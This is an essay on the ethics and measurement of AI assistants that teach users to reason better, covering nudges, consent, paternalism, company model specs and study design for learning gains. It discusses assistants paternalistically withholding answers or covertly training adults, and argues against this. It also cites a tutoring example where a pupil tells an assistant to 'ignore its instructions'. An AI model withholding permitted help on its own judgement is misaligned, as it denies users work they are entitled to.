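In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) doubts that boosts are morally better than nudges. One of his examples is an infographic about breast cancer screening that shows the effects as numbers of people, as advocates of boosting recommend. Out of 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three die with it, but with screening three others are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. Across Britain's National Health Service (NHS), this comes to about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 women treated needlessly each year.

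The NHS declined to publish the graphic, though its leaflet gives the main figures in words. Bovens suspects the NHS feared putting women off. If women who understood the numbers better stayed away, some of them would die, so he suggests that a health service might "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

In *A reply to Luc Bovens* (2025), Hertwig and his colleagues object that the graphic leaves out false positives, which frighten healthy women and lead to further tests. This is a fair criticism of the graphic, but it doesn't answer Bovens, because including false positives would probably put off even more women. Their better reply is that women differ in how they weigh one life in 200 against three needless treatments, and that neither doctors with interests of their own nor well-meaning officials should make that decision for them. An assistant likewise shouldn't keep the woman with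 the positive result confused so that she books a second test. If she understands the 7.5% and decides against the test, the assistant can tell her why that may be unwise.

Bovens has a stronger argument about permission. Advocates of boosting approve of self-nudging, as when a man hides his chocolate from himself. But he could also ask his wife to hide it, and the decision would still be his. Bovens extends this to voters, who can authorize an elected government to nudge them, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist. He concludes that whether an intervention is acceptable doesn't depend on whether we call it a "nudge" or a "boost". Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, likewise deny that the distinction makes a moral difference.

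Hertwig and colleagues reply that policymakers can still learn from the labels what aims and values are behind a policy. That may be so, but Bovens is right that permission matters more than technique. His argument is harder to apply to companies than to governments, because users don't elect an assistant's maker and can only agree to particular things it does or stop using the assistant.

### No assistant is neutral

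An assistant has to decide what to put first, how much to explain and how confident to sound. These choices can all influence the user, and a plain answer can too, if it gets her used to asking. Sunstein argues more generally, in an earlier book that Koralus discusses, that people always choose under some arrangement of the options, so nudges are inevitable and objecting to them as such is pointless.

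Koralus thinks Sunstein stretches the term "choice architecture". Sunstein applies it even to a sunny day and a romantic moon. Many old cities have layouts that nobody planned, and it would be odd to call those layouts urban planning just because people have to live somewhere. Koralus adds that many ways of rewording a choice don't really change what people choose.

With assistants, though, Sunstein has the better case. Companies train and test how their assistants respond, so plain answers are as deliberate as hints. The user can't object to a lesson merely because it influences her. But that doesn't justify every kind of influence, just as a waiter who has to describe one dish first isn't entitled to lie about the others. The user can still object if the assistant hides what it is doing, exploits her weaknesses or doesn't let her opt out. The company can also let her choose by asking once,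 when she first opens the assistant, whether she wants answers or practice.

Defaults also work largely because people tend to stick with whatever they have, so a teaching default relies on people not thinking about their settings in order to get them to think. Telling users this may not make the default much less effective. Dworkin mentions a study of end-of-life care in which telling people that someone had chosen a default for its effectiveness didn't weaken its effect. If that holds for assistants, companies have little excuse for not telling users.

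### What she would want on reflection

People sometimes have desires they wish they didn't have. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving wouldn't move him to take it. A student may likewise want the answer to a problem and also want to be someone who works it out. If the assistant holds back the answer, perhaps it is helping her be that person despite her impatience.

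In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned against dividing a person into a "real" self, which is rational and wants what is good for it, and an everyday self full of passing wishes. Someone who claims to speak for the real self can then bully the everyday one and call it freedom. Berlin accepted that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he rejected the further claim that they aren't being coerced, because deep down they agree.

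Choice engines face the same problem. In the Cosmos Institute's account of Sunstein's idea, these engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias. A man who spends his savings on a sailing boat may be neglecting his future self, or he may just love sailing. If the engine settles that question for him, its maker's idea of a rational person gradually replaces his own.

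The answer to Berlin is to rely on what people have said they want. A student who turned on study mode has told the assistant which of her desires she wants it to support. A prediction that a student will be grateful later is no substitute for this. Even if she were grateful, that would be weak evidence that the training was justified, because the training may have changed the standards by which she judges it, and a cult member may be grateful too. Frankfurt's theory doesn't help much here, because he thought it didn't matter how people came to have their desires as long as they identified with them.

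Dworkin discusses a more useful test, in which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she learned about it, and it would then stop working. A company can apply this test by telling users that its assistant is trying to improve their reasoning. If the teaching works only on people who don't know about it, they probably wouldn't have agreed to it.

### Agreeing to a change she can't foresee

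Even someone who agrees to a change may not understand what she is agreeing to. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. One of her examples is having a first child. Before a woman has her first child, nobody can know what it will be like for her, and she will later judge the decision by different values from those she held when she made it. Reports from friends who are already parents don't solve this, because those friends have changed too.

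Most lessons in reasoning aren't like this. A woman who learns to turn percentages into counts will still have the same friends and politics, and she can try one problem to see whether she likes it. Paul's argument applies better to long training that touches on someone's values. A man who spends a year learning to see quarrels from his brother's side might find that he no longer feels the anger that had kept him loyal to their mother. He may be glad of the change, but neither he nor the assistant's maker could have weighed it up when he started.

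Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how people can choose such changes sensibly. Someone who signs up for a music class because she wants to love classical music knows that she has a poor grasp of its value, and that is part of why she goes. Callard thinks the student is acting rationally and that, by working towards the new value, she helps to make herself someone who has it. So people can agree to change without a full picture of their future selves.

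But users have to do the work themselves, and it takes time, so clicking "I agree" once is poor permission for a year of moral training. The man with the quarrelsome family should know what the exercises are meant to change, and the assistant should ask him now and then whether he wants to continue. Covert teaching can't count as aspiration, because nobody can aspire to a change she doesn't know about. Teaching that is on by default isn't much better until the user notices it and decides to keep it.

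Side effects are another reason for caution about teaching people in secret. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (Joshi, 2025) argues that interfering with someone's reasoning on one subject can distort it on others, because that person's pieces of evidence bear on one another. An assistant that tries to make a user less overconfident about investments by objecting to everything she proposes might also make her doubt a friend she has good reason to trust. Joshi concludes that a justified epistemic paternalist would need to know far more than anyone usually does. A user who knows about the exercise can at least tell the assistant when it has gone wrong.

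### Children and students

Mill put the burden of proof on people who want to interfere with a competent adult for her own good, but with a child, he put it on those who object. Teachers withhold answers all the time, and few people think a teacher wrongs a ten-year-old by refusing to finish her geometry for her.

Joel Feinberg argued in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* that some rights belong to the adult a child will become, and that people can violate them long before she can use them. He discussed an American case in which Amish parents wanted to take their children out of school after eighth grade. A child with so little schooling can still become a farmer but will find it much harder to become an engineer. Similarly, a child who lets an assistant do all her reading and arithmetic may lose choices she doesn't yet know she has.

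This argument supports teaching widely useful abilities even to an unwilling child. It doesn't support training her in one contested view of how to live, which might close off choices. It also doesn't justify letting an AI company make the decision. Parents and schools have authority over children, and they answer to other people for how they use it. A sixteen-year-old can understand an explanation and deserves one, and should have more say than a seven-year-old. A child who asks what to do about a burn should get an answer immediately.

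University students are adults, but by enrolling they agree to some teaching they won't enjoy. A lecturer may set problems and withhold the solutions for a few days, and a university may reasonably provide a course assistant that does the same. The students' consent covers only the course, so it doesn't entitle their general assistant to refuse to explain a tenancy agreement because they are law students.

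### What needs permission

When a user asks for a lesson, the assistant can give it. A setting that makes her try a problem herself first needs her explicit consent, because it will sometimes frustrate her. She should be able to suspend it when she is in a hurry, unless she has deliberately ruled that out, for example until her exams are over. If the training may change her values, the assistant should also explain what it is trying to change and ask for her consent again as the training goes on.

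Milder forms of teaching need only disclosure and an easy way to opt out. An assistant may show its method by default, suggest an exercise after the answer, or ask once whether the user would like to try first. It should say why it is doing this and apply the user's choice to later conversations. Opting out also has to be easy for people who are tired or distracted. Herzog and Hertwig note that even an easy way to opt out of a nudge takes some thought and motivation to use, so the people least able to refuse a default may be the ones who end up stuck with it.

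An assistant should not secretly train adults to reason better, even if the training works. It also should not pretend not to know an answer, because then it is lying as well as refusing. If an adult has asked for an answer and turned down a lesson, the assistant should not withhold the answer unless she agreed to that rule beforehand or chose a product that openly works that way. It can still tell her, once, that she might enjoy working it out.

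## Who decides what better reasoning is

A user can decide whether an assistant may teach her to reason better, but someone still has to decide what counts as better. Logicians and statisticians agree on most of the rules of good reasoning, but psychologists have argued for decades about when a person has broken them.

### Two ways to grade one answer

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first:

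P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people made it because Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer does not count it as an error to say that Linda is more probably a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible, and people expect the details they are given to be relevant, so they take Linda's politics into account. He also pointed out that many statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, not to one woman's job. When Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the share who rated the feminist bank tellers higher fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

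Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had themselves found a similar effect of counting. They had also asked people which statement they would rather bet on, which avoids the word "probable", and more than half still chose the feminist bank teller. In 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who had sided with Gigerenzer, ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. People made the error when the question said "and are" but not when it said "who are", and the two men still disagreed about what this meant.

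The two sides of this dispute use different standards. Kahneman and Tversky compared people's judgements with the rules of logic and probability. Gigerenzer prefers ecological rationality, which judges a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it. He and Daniel Goldstein found that German students did better than American students at judging whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they guessed, correctly, that it was bigger. An assistant that trained them to gather more facts before answering might have made them worse at this.

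Even simple logic problems cause similar disputes. In a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this is a sensible habit from ordinary life. Someone who wants to know whether eating tripe makes people ill should ask tripe eaters and sick people. Asking healthy people, as strict logic would suggest, reveals little because most of them have never eaten tripe.

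These disputes matter less for an assistant than they might seem to. Both sides would teach the woman with the screening result to count people, a method Gigerenzer did much to promote. Unlike a questionnaire, an assistant can also ask a user what she took the question to mean. She needs no correction if she meant that the feminist bank teller makes a better story, but she does if she would bet that this description is the more likely one.

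### Ladders of maturity

Progress in moral or personal judgement is much harder to define. From the late 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked boys whether Heinz, a man whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford, should steal it. Kohlberg scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. He arranged the reasons in six stages, from avoiding punishment, through pleasing others and keeping the law, up to universal principles of justice.

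Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken one moral outlook for maturity. She compared two eleven-year-olds. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money, and called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison just when his wife needed him, and wanted the couple to talk it over with the druggist. Amy scored about a full stage lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale.

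Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found few differences between the sexes, which weakens Gilligan's objection if she meant that the scale marks women down in general. Her objection to the scoring itself is stronger. Amy's answer could well be wiser than Jake's, and nothing in the interviews shows that reasoning from principles is better than looking after the people involved. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies from 27 countries gives another reason to doubt the scoring. Researchers found the lower stages nearly everywhere, but they found the highest stages mainly among city dwellers and the middle class, and not in traditional villages. Either villagers reason less well about right and wrong, or the highest stages describe the ideals of educated city people.

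Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, describes stages of adult development in *In Over Our Heads* (1994). People with a "socialized" mind take their values from family, faith or employer, while people with a "self-authoring" mind judge those values by a standard of their own. A few people reach a later stage, where they also see the limits of their own standard. Kegan thinks modern life requires self-authorship and that many adults haven't reached it. He would deny that this favours any creed, since a devout Muslim can hold her faith with either a socialized or a self-authoring mind. But if she believes that obeying God is better than following her own standard, she won't agree that she is a stage behind.

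### When seeing the other side has a price

Even perspective-taking, which sounds harmless by comparison, may have drawbacks. If a union representative practises it with an assistant during a pay dispute, seeing management's side should help her predict the next offer. It may also make her less willing to hold out, which is what her members elected her to do.

People can understand an opponent without giving way, as an abolitionist in the 1850s could have understood a slaveholder's fears and owed him no concessions. So a company can more easily defend training people to understand accurately what others think and want than training them to be moved by it. But an exercise meant to improve accuracy may also make people more easily moved, and the representative should know this before she starts.

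Loyalty can conflict even with weighing evidence. Sarah Stroud argued in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006) that a good friend doesn't judge her friend's conduct as a stranger would. If she hears that he has stolen from the office, she looks harder for an innocent explanation and is slower to conclude that he did it. If Stroud is right, an assistant that taught the friend to be equally calibrated about everyone would improve her judgment but make her a worse friend. One could reply that loyalty is about what people do, so she can believe he is guilty and still find him a lawyer. But many people would feel betrayed by a friend like that, and she can't use the laws of probability to decide which kind of friend to be.

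### States, companies and the good life

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about governments. Perfectionists think a state may promote some ways of life because they are better than others. Supporters of neutrality think a state shouldn't base its policies on a view about which way of life is best.

Joseph Raz defended perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from manipulation and coercion. He thought governments should help provide these conditions. He would let them subsidise good pursuits, but he opposed using force against bad ones that harm no one.

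John Rawls took the other side in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, even if they are all reasonable. Because the state's power belongs to all of them, he argued, they should settle fundamental matters on grounds they could all reasonably accept. He therefore wanted schools to teach children their rights and how to cooperate as citizens, but he didn't want the state to require an education in autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life, which he associated with Kant and Mill. Much of the case for teaching users to think for themselves comes from Kant and Mill, so Rawls would not have wanted a government to impose such teaching.

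Unlike a government, a company has no police, and people who dislike its assistant can leave. Rawls let churches and universities teach their own ideals for much the same reason, and on his view a small firm could sell an assistant that trains people to be Stoics. But only India and China have more people than ChatGPT has weekly users. Its rivals may have made similar choices, pupils can't leave the assistant their school installed, and users can't vote the makers out. These are good reasons for a very large company to show some of the restraint in teaching ideals that Rawls asked of states, at least in what its assistant does before a user has chosen anything.

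Raz's permission applies less well to companies. He thought an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. A company could meet this test on tax forms, where people can check its record, but it has no such record on how to live.

So by default, a general assistant should try to build abilities that are useful to people with almost any view of the good life, such as counting cases and knowing how sure to be. It should help people move up Kegan's developmental stages only if they ask. These defaults still aren't neutral in their effects, as Rawls admitted of his own proposals. For example, someone who thinks it is wrong to question a religious teacher may object to any practice in weighing evidence.

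### Five candidates

**The user** has the most obvious claim to decide, because it is her mind. But she may not know what her reasoning lacks. For example, an overconfident investor may ask an assistant to make him more decisive when he needs to be less sure.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's account of how it intends Claude to behave, leans towards letting the user decide. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. It makes an exception if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. But it also says Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing and foster "independent thinking over reliance on Claude".

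These aims can conflict. For example, a junior programmer asks Claude for code every day and has never said he wants to learn. He might endorse this on reflection, or he might be horrified in two years to find that he can't do his job without help. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to handle such cases with judgement rather than a formula, drawing on widely shared ideas such as that flattery is corrosive, moralising is disrespectful and supporting someone's growth is a form of care. So unless the programmer says what he wants, Claude chooses how to help him based on a guess.

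**The developer** has to choose how the assistant behaves when the user has expressed no view, and it can look across millions of conversations to find problems that no single user would notice. But nobody gave it a mandate to decide what better reasoning is, and its staff may share assumptions that its users don't.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states such an assumption openly. By default, an assistant should assume that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If a request seems to conflict with a user's goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. This is a guideline, the level of instruction that is easiest to override, and a user can override it without saying so. OpenAI also writes that an assistant's goal is "to assist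 humanity, not to shape it". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes in the two later versions concern teenagers, false premises and how an assistant describes its own abilities.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much this default can affect a response. A man who is sick of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter because he is quitting tomorrow. He has previously told the assistant that he is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest other paths before it drafts anything, and classes simply writing the letter as a violation. But the man's wish to leave is as much his own as his wish to save. A friend would remind him about the home, but could write the letter as well.

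In another example, a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. In the approved reply, the assistant tells her that only she can decide and asks when things started to change. This example falls under a rule that users can't override, so a woman who has already thought about breaking up for months may find it hard to get a blunt opinion.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to obey users' instructions, but when users haven't given any, OpenAI still decides what the model does by setting the default. OpenAI adds that anyone on its staff can propose changes and that dozens of them have contributed text. Those staff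 come from many professions, but they all work for OpenAI.

**A school or employer** that deploys an assistant can claim authority over the work it is responsible for. In OpenAI's example, a ninth-grade algebra tutor is instructed to give only hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the tutor to keep hinting until the pupil works out the answer himself. That seems right, because the school answers to his parents for whether he learns algebra.

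But OpenAI also gives businesses broad latitude because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition does little to protect a ninth-grader, who can't switch to another provider, or an employee who needs the job. An insurer may reasonably use an assistant to train its staff to see a claim from the customer's side. If it used the same assistant to get them to see a pay dispute from the managers' side, it would be using its authority over their work to influence what they think about their own interests.

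**Experts** know which methods work and, where outcomes can settle the matter, what counts as a right answer. OpenAI based its principles for teenage users on developmental science and previewed them with the American Psychological Association. Relying on experts is sensible for a question such as which kinds of reply might harm a fourteen-year-old. But experts disagree, as Kahneman and Gigerenzer did, and they can present their own ideals as findings, as Kohlberg did. A statistician can tell the woman with the screening result that 80% is the wrong answer, but he has no special knowledge of whether she should spend her evening learning why.

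**Public deliberation** would give the people affected a say. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an assistant. OpenAI gathered public input through a process it calls Collective Alignment, then made several changes to the September 2025 version of the Model Spec. This can expose assumptions that a company's staff all share. But 1,000 Americans can't represent users in Lagos or Jakarta, a majority can vote for a kind of reasoning that a minority finds alien, and the company still decides what to adopt. Voting is better suited to setting an assistant's defaults than to deciding what any one person should become.

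Different people can make different parts of this decision. For the woman with the screening result, statisticians can say what the right answer is, and she can decide whether to learn the method. The maker needs to decide only what the assistant does until she has chosen, and should preferably ask the public first.

### Who writes the menu

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want users to have most of the say. In their May 2026 paper, they argue that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and that its goals should be "user-authored". They compare an assistant to a lawyer, whose client benefits from the lawyer's better judgement but still makes the final choice. They don't want assistants simply to satisfy preferences, because people may prefer flattery over truth, or a quick answer over understanding.

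Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn that their project could turn into paternalism if a system had hidden beliefs about what is good, pushed users towards a few values and passed this off as benevolence. They decline to choose between theories on which a good life consists of happiness, satisfied desires, certain objective goods or the exercise of human excellence. But these theories can lead to different advice. The frightened woman would probably be happier with a plain answer tonight, whereas someone who puts human excellence first might want her to do the sum. Someone has to decide how to weigh her happiness against her excellence, and Laukkonen and colleagues say that who specifies the values is one of the questions researchers have neglected.

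Letting users set their own goals is supposed to settle who decides what better reasoning is, but it gives them only part of the decision. Suppose a settings page offers to make a user a "critical thinker", an "empathetic listener" or a "focused worker". She can freely pick one, but she can't choose to become more devout, more loyal or harder to persuade, because nobody listed those options, and she may never see what standard lies behind "critical thinker". If she instead writes her own goal, such as "help me think more clearly about my family", the assistant has to interpret "clearly", and its interpretation will come from its training. If she never opens the settings page, she gets the default.

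Still, moving the problem to a menu makes it easier to deal with, because outsiders can read a menu, complain about it and write a better one. A company could publish the standard behind each option, always include plain answers as a choice, and let groups such as churches, trade unions and patients' groups add their own options. This resembles what Laukkonen and colleagues call "polycentric" governance, in which many legitimate bodies share oversight and none is a "moral chokepoint". They want the underlying models to be as broad as possible so that communities can adapt them.

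This has two limits. A small number of companies train the most capable models, so a hundred communities may be adapting the same few sets of assumptions. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves worry that training data could reflect the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco. Local authorities can also be more overbearing than distant ones. A congregation could set up an assistant that teaches its teenagers to treat doubt as an error in reasoning. A seventeen-year-old who had no part in writing the assistant's goals would need a way to switch to another one without asking the elders.

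### What pays

Companies also have money at stake in the choice of target. A lesson takes the user several minutes today, but the benefit may come next year, in a doctor's office, when the user isn't using the app. A company that judges its assistant by ratings and return visits will notice if users dislike the time a lesson takes, but it will miss the later benefit. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time at two of its settings because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Users who dislike waiting for a reply are unlikely to give high ratings to an assistant that asks them to work through a problem themselves.

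A subscription business has the opposite temptation, to sell self-improvement that never ends, because it would profit if users always had another stage to reach.

Both companies promise to resist such pressures. OpenAI has committed to optimising responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, though they also describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission. These promises are useful because critics can hold the companies to them. But somebody has to decide which time is beneficial. If an assistant assumes that everyone wants to learn and improve, an extra hour of lessons counts as a benefit almost by definition. Products can also behave in ways their makers don't intend. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a model to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…",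 a familiar way to keep people reading.

### Thinking alike

Even a good target could do harm if everyone adopted it. Suppose five members of a hospital board vote on yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because the others often outvote a member who is wrong. Then an assistant teaches all five the same method. Each is now right 80% of the time, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority's accuracy falls to 80% even though every member reasons better.

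This is an extreme case. If the members' errors had stayed independent, the board would have improved to 94%. It does worse than before only if the members answer in lockstep on more than about three-quarters of the questions. Sharing a method needn't make them do so, since people who all count cases correctly will still have different experience and evidence.

The risk is greater when the assistant influences which considerations people think of at all. Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and they want it to avoid "a homogenization of views". An assistant can homogenize views without stating any of its own. The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers propose asks a user whose principles conflict which one comes first. Someone who hears this reasonable question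 every week may come to think that moral problems are mostly about ranking principles. Another assistant might instead ask who will be hurt and whether the user has talked to them.

A company could preserve some variety by giving different users different kinds of questions. But if it thought one kind was better, it would be giving some people what it considered worse help for the sake of everyone else, and it would need to tell them. Offering both kinds and letting people switch would be fairer. If everyone got the same kind, fewer people might answer as Amy did after many millions of conversations, and that change would register as progress on Kohlberg's scale.

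## How a lasting gain in reasoning can be measured

Once people agree on what counts as better reasoning, they still have to find out whether an assistant helps anyone achieve it. Many studies measure only how well people do while using the assistant, which depends as much on the assistant as on them.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, complain that research on AI in education often confuses performance with learning. A student who crams the night before an exam may do well but remember little of the material later. They discuss a 69-study review of whether ChatGPT and similar tools help students learn. The review found a large benefit, but it measured academic performance, and Yan and colleagues think the benefit probably reflects immediate success on the task. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), of the 51 studies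 that contributed to the estimated benefit, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 didn't report whether they did, and nine clearly prohibited it.

### What a study has to show

Researchers studying reasoning capacity have to test people without the assistant and decide which other aids to remove. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that a test that allows ordinary web searches measures a different ability from one that allows no aids, even though neither allows AI.

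The study also needs a comparison group, because people can improve for other reasons, such as taking the same kind of test twice. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, so that the keenest don't all end up with the assistant. Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated.

Measuring retention also requires a delay before the test. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, but warns that a test after one week can't establish that an effect lasts for months. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested them unaided immediately and a week later. The students who had used AI did better both times, but their advantage was smaller after a week, so testing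 only on the first day would have exaggerated the benefit.

Finally, the test needs new problems to measure transfer. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. Someone who has learned to spot this mismatch shows near transfer if she notices it in an advertisement for a protein bar, and far transfer if she notices it when a head teacher recommends a reading scheme for struggling pupils because it worked at a selective school. Far transfer matters most for the claim that an assistant improves reasoning in general, and it is the hardest to produce.

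Reusing old problems can also mislead researchers because people tend to find a statement more believable merely from having seen it before. In an experiment on a fact-checking assistant, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (*Althea*, 2026) dealt with this by retesting users ten days later on five repeated claims and five new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups take a reasoning test and both average 50 out of 100. One group then practises with an assistant, and the other practises alone for the same amount of time. A month later, both take a new test of equal difficulty without any help.

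| Group | Before | During practice | A month later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the assistant | 50 | 85 | 55 |
| Practised alone | 50 | not tested | 58 |

A company could advertise the 35-point rise from 50 to 85. A more careful one might report that users improved by 5 points on their own. But people who never used the assistant improved by 8, so the effect of practising with it rather than alone is

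(55 − 50) − (58 − 50) = −3 points

Whether the assistant appears to help depends on the comparison group. If a further group had spent the time on crosswords and scored 52, the assistant group would have done 3 points better than people with no practice and 3 points worse than people with ordinary practice. The assistant group's drop from 85 to 55 was not a 30-point loss of skill, because they could never score 85 on their own.

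To compare results from different tests, researchers use a standardised effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20,

d = −3 ÷ 20 = −0.15

This is a small effect. The average person who had used the assistant would do better than about 44% of those who practised alone, rather than the 50% expected if the assistant made no difference. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The review that Yan and colleagues criticise reported 0.7, using Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples.

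With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −8.5 to +2.5 points, so the assistant might be doing real harm or a little good. A study would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and many real studies have far fewer. *Beyond Access* (2026) tested a guided assistant in a statistics course. Students who used it scored 14 points higher on the final exam than students without AI, but the interval ran from about −3 to +31, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant works.

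The aided score isn't a reliable guide to who has learned most. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

### Tests of reasoning

The best-known short test is the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced it to measure whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. In one of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

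This is also a maths problem. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, gave 252 people six questions of this type and 18 ordinary maths problems, only some of which had a tempting wrong answer. A single ability explained performance on all of them. The questions with a tempting wrong answer predicted performance on other reasoning tasks no better than equally good maths questions without one. So an assistant that taught algebra might raise its users' scores without making them more reflective.

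Many people also know the questions already. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, used a popular four-question version that requires less maths, and 41% to 75% of participants had seen any given question before. The version's reliability was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so roughly half the variation in scores was noise. Weatherhead and colleagues also picked four less familiar trick questions from online sources and asked people what they would do in two imagined situations. In one, alarming customer reviews of a restaurant contradict professional critics just before a birthday dinner. High scorers were more likely to say they would phone the restaurant or look up its hygiene record, but they were no more likely to make the decision that the better evidence supported.

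Longer critical-thinking tests cover more skills. The oldest and most widely used is the Watson-Glaser, which asks people to judge inferences, assumptions and arguments. Šeboková, Ráczová and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric evaluation of the full and shortened versions of the WGCTA-II*, found that published estimates of its reliability range from 0.17 to 0.74, though the publisher's figures for a revised version are above 0.8. They note that test developers tend to report better results than independent researchers do. Analyses also suggest that the test measures one general skill instead of the five it is supposed to separate, so a higher score on the inference section alone would not be good evidence that an assistant had improved its users' inference in particular.

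Butler (2024), in *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking*, reviewed eight tests and found that only a few had been shown to predict what people do in everyday life. On one of these, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, people with higher scores reported fewer mishaps such as late fees, forgotten exams and arrests for drunk driving, relative to their opportunities to have them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training people to score higher would prevent such mishaps. According to *A protocol for a randomised active-controlled trial*, the Halpern test uses 25 realistic situations and has detected differences between teaching methods in earlier studies. Half of its questions are open-ended, so people have to mark them, and the markers shouldn't know who used the assistant.

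The most ambitious test is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak presented in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). They argued that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. Its 20 subtests include ones on probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and belief in conspiracy theories. The full version can take about three hours, which is a lot to ask of volunteers who have to take it more than once. It also combines the subtests into one score, which requires deciding how much a point for probability is worth compared with a point for rejecting conspiracy theories.

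People can be able to reason well without being inclined to. Scales of actively open-minded thinking are meant to measure the inclination. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I should consider evidence against my own beliefs." These scales are quick to complete, but anyone can agree with that statement and then ignore the evidence. An assistant could quickly raise its users' scores by telling them that open-mindedness is good, even if their reasoning didn't improve.

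### Scoring confidence

The usual tool for measuring calibration is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of answers, p is the probability she gave that an answer was right, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

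Suppose a user answers five questions, says she is 90% sure each time and gets three right. Her score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 5 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% each time. If she had said 60%, her score would have been (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) ÷ 5 = 0.24. This improvement would come from judging more accurately how much she knew, without knowing any more about the subject.

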